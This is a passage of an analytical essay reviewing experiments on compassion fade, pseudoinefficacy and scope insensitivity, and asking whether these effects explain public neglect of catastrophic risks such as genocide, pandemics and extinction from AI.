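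The samples were also small. In the last experiment, only 61 students were in the comparison between the child alone and the child with six others. If the true effect were d = 0.24, as in the national sample, an experiment of that size would find a significant result only about one time in seven. Either Swedish students react much more strongly than Americans, or the small experiments exaggerate the effect.

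### Whether the effect is irrational

Västfjäll and colleagues call pseudoinefficacy "non-rational" because being unable to help some people is no reason to neglect those we can help. They adapt a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer, in which you walk past a shallow pond and see a child drowning. In their version, you also see a second child drowning farther away, whom you can't reach. They ask whether you would be less motivated to rescue the first child, and whether you should be.

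As an argument about action this is convincing. The rescue does the first child exactly as much good as before, so the second child is no reason to stay on the bank. (A donor is in a slightly different position, because news of a larger need might reasonably lead her to look for a charity that does more with the same money.)

However, the experiments mostly measured how much warm glow people expected to feel from helping, not how much they helped. Someone who pulled one child out of a pond and watched the other drown would feel terrible, and nobody would call that a mistake. Similarly, a participant who expects less warm glow from feeding Nayani while six other children go without may be accurately predicting a fitting emotion. She would be irrational only if she then helped less, so the argument depends on a link between warm glow and giving.

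Västfjäll and colleagues cite earlier research in which warm glow predicted donations. But they acknowledge that bad feelings such as guilt can also lead people to give, and that the link in their own experiments is "not entirely clear".

### Whether it changes giving

An earlier version of the paper, *Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2014), contained two further experiments on this question. In a pilot test, some participants had reacted to the unhelped children with strong warm glow and large donations. The researchers therefore asked 662 Oregon students, who had each seen one child they could help and six they could not, how the six had affected them. Of these students, 190 said the six had made them want to help more, 203 said less, and 269 reported neither. Out of an imaginary $25, those who wanted to help more offered $14.24 on average, those who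 wanted to help less offered $9.45, and the rest offered $10.81.

Because every student saw the six children, the experiment can't show whether seeing them raised or lowered giving overall. The students also classified themselves, and generous people may be more likely to describe themselves as motivated.

The last experiment, with 353 Americans, did include a comparison. Some participants read that the six other children could not be helped, and others read that other donors had already helped them. Participants chose a donation of up to $50, and the researchers paid a random selection of these donations to Save the Children from their own funds. The average donation did not differ significantly between the two versions. Demotivated participants gave about $13 when the six children went without help and over $20 when someone else had helped them, while motivated participants showed no such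 increase. This pattern was just significant (p = .04), but it depends on only 51 demotivated people. They also answered the questions about motivation after reading their version, which could have influenced which group they ended up in.

Västfjäll and colleagues suggest that motivated people may feel just as bad but cope by helping. They cite a master's thesis by Mayorga in which demotivated students scored higher on neuroticism and had more trouble managing negative emotions. If people do differ in this way, awareness of unhelped victims could change who gives without changing how much a charity receives. The 2015 paper includes none of this and reports only the experiments in which the unhelped children lowered warm glow or donations.

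Popular accounts go further than the evidence. Behavioral Scientist's *How 'Proportion Dominance' Gets in the Way of Effective Giving* says that donors give less when reminded of people they aren't helping. The best support for this is the experiment by Small and colleagues, in which adding statistics to the letter about one girl lowered real donations. But Hart and colleagues found no drop when they presented one mother alongside millions of people. Neither experiment presented the millions as impossible to help.

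Related work on charitable causes is also mixed. Ein-Gar and Give'on (2022), in *The Influence of Proportion Dominance and Global Need Perception on Donations*, asked 207 students to choose the causes they cared about most and then consider a campaign for one of them. Students who had to choose four causes were more willing to donate than students who had to choose eight. In later studies, people could choose up to seven causes, and those who chose more saw more need in the world and gave more. This second result is only a correlation, though it held after controlling for general attitudes to helping. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that thinking about more needs generally discourages donors.

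No independent team appears to have repeated the 2015 experiments, with or without real donations. The claim that unhelped victims reduce giving is therefore untested rather than refuted, and even the evidence for an effect on warm glow comes from a single group. A proper test with real money would need about 540 people in two equal groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.24. That is nearly six times as many people as took part in the only published experiment that measured donations.

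## Whether these effects explain indifference to catastrophic risk

Psychologists have used these experiments to explain why the public and governments do so little about dangers that could kill very many people. Paul Slovic made the best-known such argument in an essay on genocide, *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007). He asks why good people have repeatedly ignored mass murder. In 1994, for example, the United Nations cut its peacekeeping force in Rwanda from 2,500 to 270 during a slaughter that killed 800,000 people.

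Slovic attributes apathy toward genocide to people's limited capacity to feel. He first considers a curve of diminishing response, but concedes that it can't fully explain the apathy, because it implies a strong response to the first deaths that would continue as the deaths mounted. He then proposes a second curve, in which feeling is strongest for one victim, begins to decline at two and collapses at some larger number. In 2007 the evidence for a decline was thin, consisting of Kogut and Ritov's experiments and an unpublished Swedish experiment on responses to two children. Slovic wrote that his account "clearly needs further testing and development".

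In 2014, Västfjäll and colleagues linked compassion fade to inaction over "large-scale human and environmental catastrophes" and said that efforts to prevent future disasters "meet the same psychic numbness we document here". However, their experiments were about donations to children in need and did not test support for prevention.

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about artificial intelligence, infers from research on scope insensitivity that a threat to 100 million lives does not move people ten times as much as a threat to 10 million. In one survey he cites, people said how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds, and the averages were $80, $78 and $88. In another, people offered only about four times as much to reduce a risk from drinking water when the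 stated risk was 600 times as high.

Very little work applies these effects to catastrophe from AI. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, an online essay, lists scope insensitivity among the reasons people may misjudge such risks, but adds that they may overestimate or underestimate them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opinions about AI, records the argument that people "do not viscerally grasp AI danger". This is close to Slovic's idea, but it concerns how abstract the danger is rather than how many people it threatens.

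As an explanation of why people neglect catastrophic risk, the argument needs four claims to be true:

- People are indifferent to catastrophic risks.
- Concern falls, or at least fails to grow, as more lives are at stake.
- Results from appeals for one to eight children also hold for billions of people, some not yet born, under an uncertain threat that includes oneself.
- These effects explain neglect better than other causes do, such as disbelief in the risk.

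### Worry without priority

Polls show that many Americans worry about technology. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, although that question covers much more than catastrophic risk. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that 41 percent of Americans were concerned that some technology would end the human race, and 45 percent were not.

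Worry does not seem to become a priority, however. Lakshya Jain reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). Extinction because of AI seemed likely to 27 percent of them, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not name AI. That leaves about 2 points of the 27, so roughly 7 percent of the people who expected extinction put AI in their top two, hardly more than among voters in general. (The published figures are rounded, so this is a rough estimate.)

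A person can care about AI and still put two other issues first, so "don't care" is too strong a description. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked about extinction from any cause, and the answers varied greatly with the question. Of 185 Americans, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. The median respondent thought the world spent 2 percent of its income on reducing it and should spend 11 percent. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

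These people say they are worried. None of the surveys measured what they do, and agreeing with a statement commits them to nothing. A defender of Slovic could also reply that people report a concern they don't really feel. Still, the question is why stated worry leads to so little priority or action, which is narrower than the question of why people are indifferent.

### Flat concern and falling concern

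The strong version of the argument is that people care less about a threat to millions than about a threat to a few. This requires the response to fall as the number of victims grows, but the larger experiments on compassion fade mostly found that it stayed flat or rose slightly. Defenders' best reply is a weaker version, which requires only a flat response. If one danger threatens a million times as many people as another, equal concern about both is a serious failure, whether or not adding a second child to an appeal reduces donations.

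Even if concern rises somewhat with the size of a risk, it would still rise far less than the risk does. In the drinking-water survey, a 600-fold increase in risk raised the amount people offered to pay fourfold, which fits a curve where the response grows as the risk to the power of about 0.22. If the same curve continued, a danger a million times greater would draw only about 20 times the response. Slovic's remedy also doesn't depend on concern declining as the numbers grow. He wants laws and institutions that commit governments in advance to act, so that the response no longer depends on feeling. He admits that this is hard, since the United States took 40 years to ratify the Genocide Convention of 1948.

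A flat response explains why concern doesn't grow as the number of lives at risk rises, but not why it would be low to begin with. If people felt as strongly about the survival of humanity as they do about one child trapped in a well, they would hardly be apathetic. Slovic raised the same objection to his first curve. Scope insensitivity can help explain why extinction doesn't rank far above every other issue, but not why it ranks below law and order.

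Coleman and colleagues also tested whether making the scale of extinction obvious changes priorities. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century to become society's highest priority. Half first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Answering the city question first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent. But when participants then weighed extinction against five other problems, on a scale from −3 to +3, the two groups gave nearly the same answers (0.64 with the city question and 0.54 without).

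If insensitivity to scale were the main reason people give extinction a low priority, the city question should have raised that priority. The test isn't decisive, because participants who had just written a percentage for a city may have written a lower one for the world to be consistent, without feeling the difference.

In a further experiment with 568 people, Coleman and colleagues taught half of them to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. This training did not change priorities either. They suggest that such priorities may be "relatively fixed", but there is some reason to doubt this, because the average without any intervention was 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. The difference suggests that the answers depend a good deal on the questions that come before.

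### From a few children to everyone

A donor who reads about a hungry child is safe herself and knows the child's need is certain, whereas a threat of extinction is uncertain and would kill the donor too. Even someone who felt nothing for strangers would have a strong reason to prevent extinction, so compassion fade can't explain why people would neglect a threat to their own lives and families. Slovic's argument is more plausible for genocide in a distant country, which is much closer to the laboratory experiments.

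Another problem is that most experiments stop at eight or twelve victims, and none has located the "higher value" at which Slovic's curve collapses. Two lines of research come somewhat closer to catastrophic risk.

In 2013, researchers reported three experiments on donations to threatened animals. The participants were American students, who later said whether they considered themselves environmentalists. In the experiment with real money, 171 students received $5 and an appeal for one, two or eight named pandas. Non-environmentalists gave $3.50 for one panda, $2.83 for two and $2.25 for eight. Environmentalists gave $2.50, $3.30 and $2.93, with no significant trend. Across all students, the number of pandas made no difference. The other two experiments used hypothetical donations. In one, non-environmentalists offered $6.21 of an imaginary $10 for a single named polar bear and $4.64 for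 the whole population. Environmentalists offered about $7 for the population and slightly less for the single bear.

The panda result depends on about 28 non-environmentalists per group. The students also described themselves only after donating, so giving money to pandas may have led some of them to call themselves environmentalists. If the pattern is real, it is a problem for the wider argument, because it suggests that compassion fades among people who already had little interest in the cause, and their lack of interest alone might explain their inaction.

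Judgments of human extinction are closer still. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80 percent dead or the one between 80 percent and everyone. A person who chooses the second thinks that extinction is uniquely bad, presumably because it also destroys the future. These are the percentages who chose it in samples of 1,251 British and 855 American participants, counting only those who had given the expected ranking:

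| Version of the question | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| People die | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, but any survivors' descendants enjoy a far better world | 77% | 67% |

All the increases over the first row were significant except the American one for sterility. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people pay little attention to the lost future because they feel strongly for the immediate victims, which is nearly the opposite of numbness. Every version gave the same percentages for the catastrophes, so insensitivity to numbers can't explain why the answers changed so much.

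However, the experiment doesn't rule out numbness. Someone who gives every death equal weight will find the first difference greater, because 80 percent is four times 20 percent, and someone who cares less about each additional death will find it greater still. Most participants could therefore have given the same answer whether or not they were numb to numbers.

### Other reasons for neglect

Complete disbelief does not explain indifference to extinction risk well, because Coleman and colleagues' median American participant put the chance of extinction within about a century at 5 percent, and their median Chinese participant put it at 15 percent. Many people may still think the risk is too small to be the top priority. The median American said it would have to reach 30 percent first, and the median Chinese participant said 40 percent.

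Distance in time has better support as an explanation, because a short reminder about the long-term future roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. Growiec and Prettner (2025) offer a different explanation based on time in *The Paradox of Doom*. In their economic model, the prospect of extinction makes people more impatient, so a greater threat reduces their incentive to invest in preventing it. This explanation doesn't require people to lack compassion, but it is a theoretical result and not a measurement of how people behave.

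People may also leave the problem to others. Coleman and colleagues found that 92 percent of Americans thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk. Asked who could make a meaningful difference, they rated governments 5.8 on a seven-point scale and ordinary citizens 3.0. Yudkowsky adds the bystander effect, the tendency to act less readily in an emergency when others are present. In one experiment, 75 percent of people who were alone in a room reported smoke coming from under a door, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. The smoke threatened the participants themselves, so the bystander effect, unlike compassion fade, applies naturally to dangers that people face themselves.

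Some of Slovic's own evidence suggests that attention matters too. In 2004, the three main American networks gave the genocide in Darfur 26 minutes on their nightly news. Viewers who had barely heard about the deaths could not have been numbed by how many there were. By contrast, the Asian tsunami that December was heavily reported and drew more than $1 billion in private donations.

The same may be true of AI. Fortune (2026) argues that when Geoffrey Hinton, a prominent AI scientist, quit his job and warned about the technology in 2023, the public responded little because there was no existing backlash for his warning to build on. By 2026 there was a backlash, partly over data centers. The number of lives at stake in warnings of extinction was the same in both years, so numbness to large numbers can't explain the change. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites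 a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about existential risk from AI made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme, while jobs and children were the most effective. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers that have no link to their own experience. The test doesn't show why some themes worked better, but job losses would also affect millions of people, so the large number of victims doesn't seem to be why existential risk did worst.

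None of these studies measured compassion fade alongside other explanations for the neglect, so nobody knows how much of it each one causes. Yudkowsky lists about ten possible reasons for inaction and warns against using psychology to settle whether a risk is real. Someone who doubts that AI could cause extinction may be wrong, but showing this requires evidence about AI rather than a diagnosis of bias.

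### When a useful step leaves most of the risk

Pseudoinefficacy could apply to catastrophic risk, but only in some cases. A citizen who decides that nothing she does will change the chance of nuclear war is probably right, or close to it. Her inaction is not pseudoinefficacy, because she is not giving up an effective step.

A health official might gladly pay for a program that cuts the chance of a deadly pandemic from 1 percent to zero, but refuse to pay the same amount for one that cuts it from 10 percent to 9 percent. Both programs would lower the risk by one percentage point and save the same number of lives on average. If she refuses because the remaining 9 percent makes the effort feel pointless, she may be showing pseudoinefficacy.

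Even then, other explanations are possible. The first program removes a tenth of the risk and the second removes all of it, so proportion dominance predicts the same choice. She may also know of a better use for the money. To identify pseudoinefficacy, an experiment would have to show that bad feelings about the remaining risk reduced her willingness to act, and the existing experiments do not show this.
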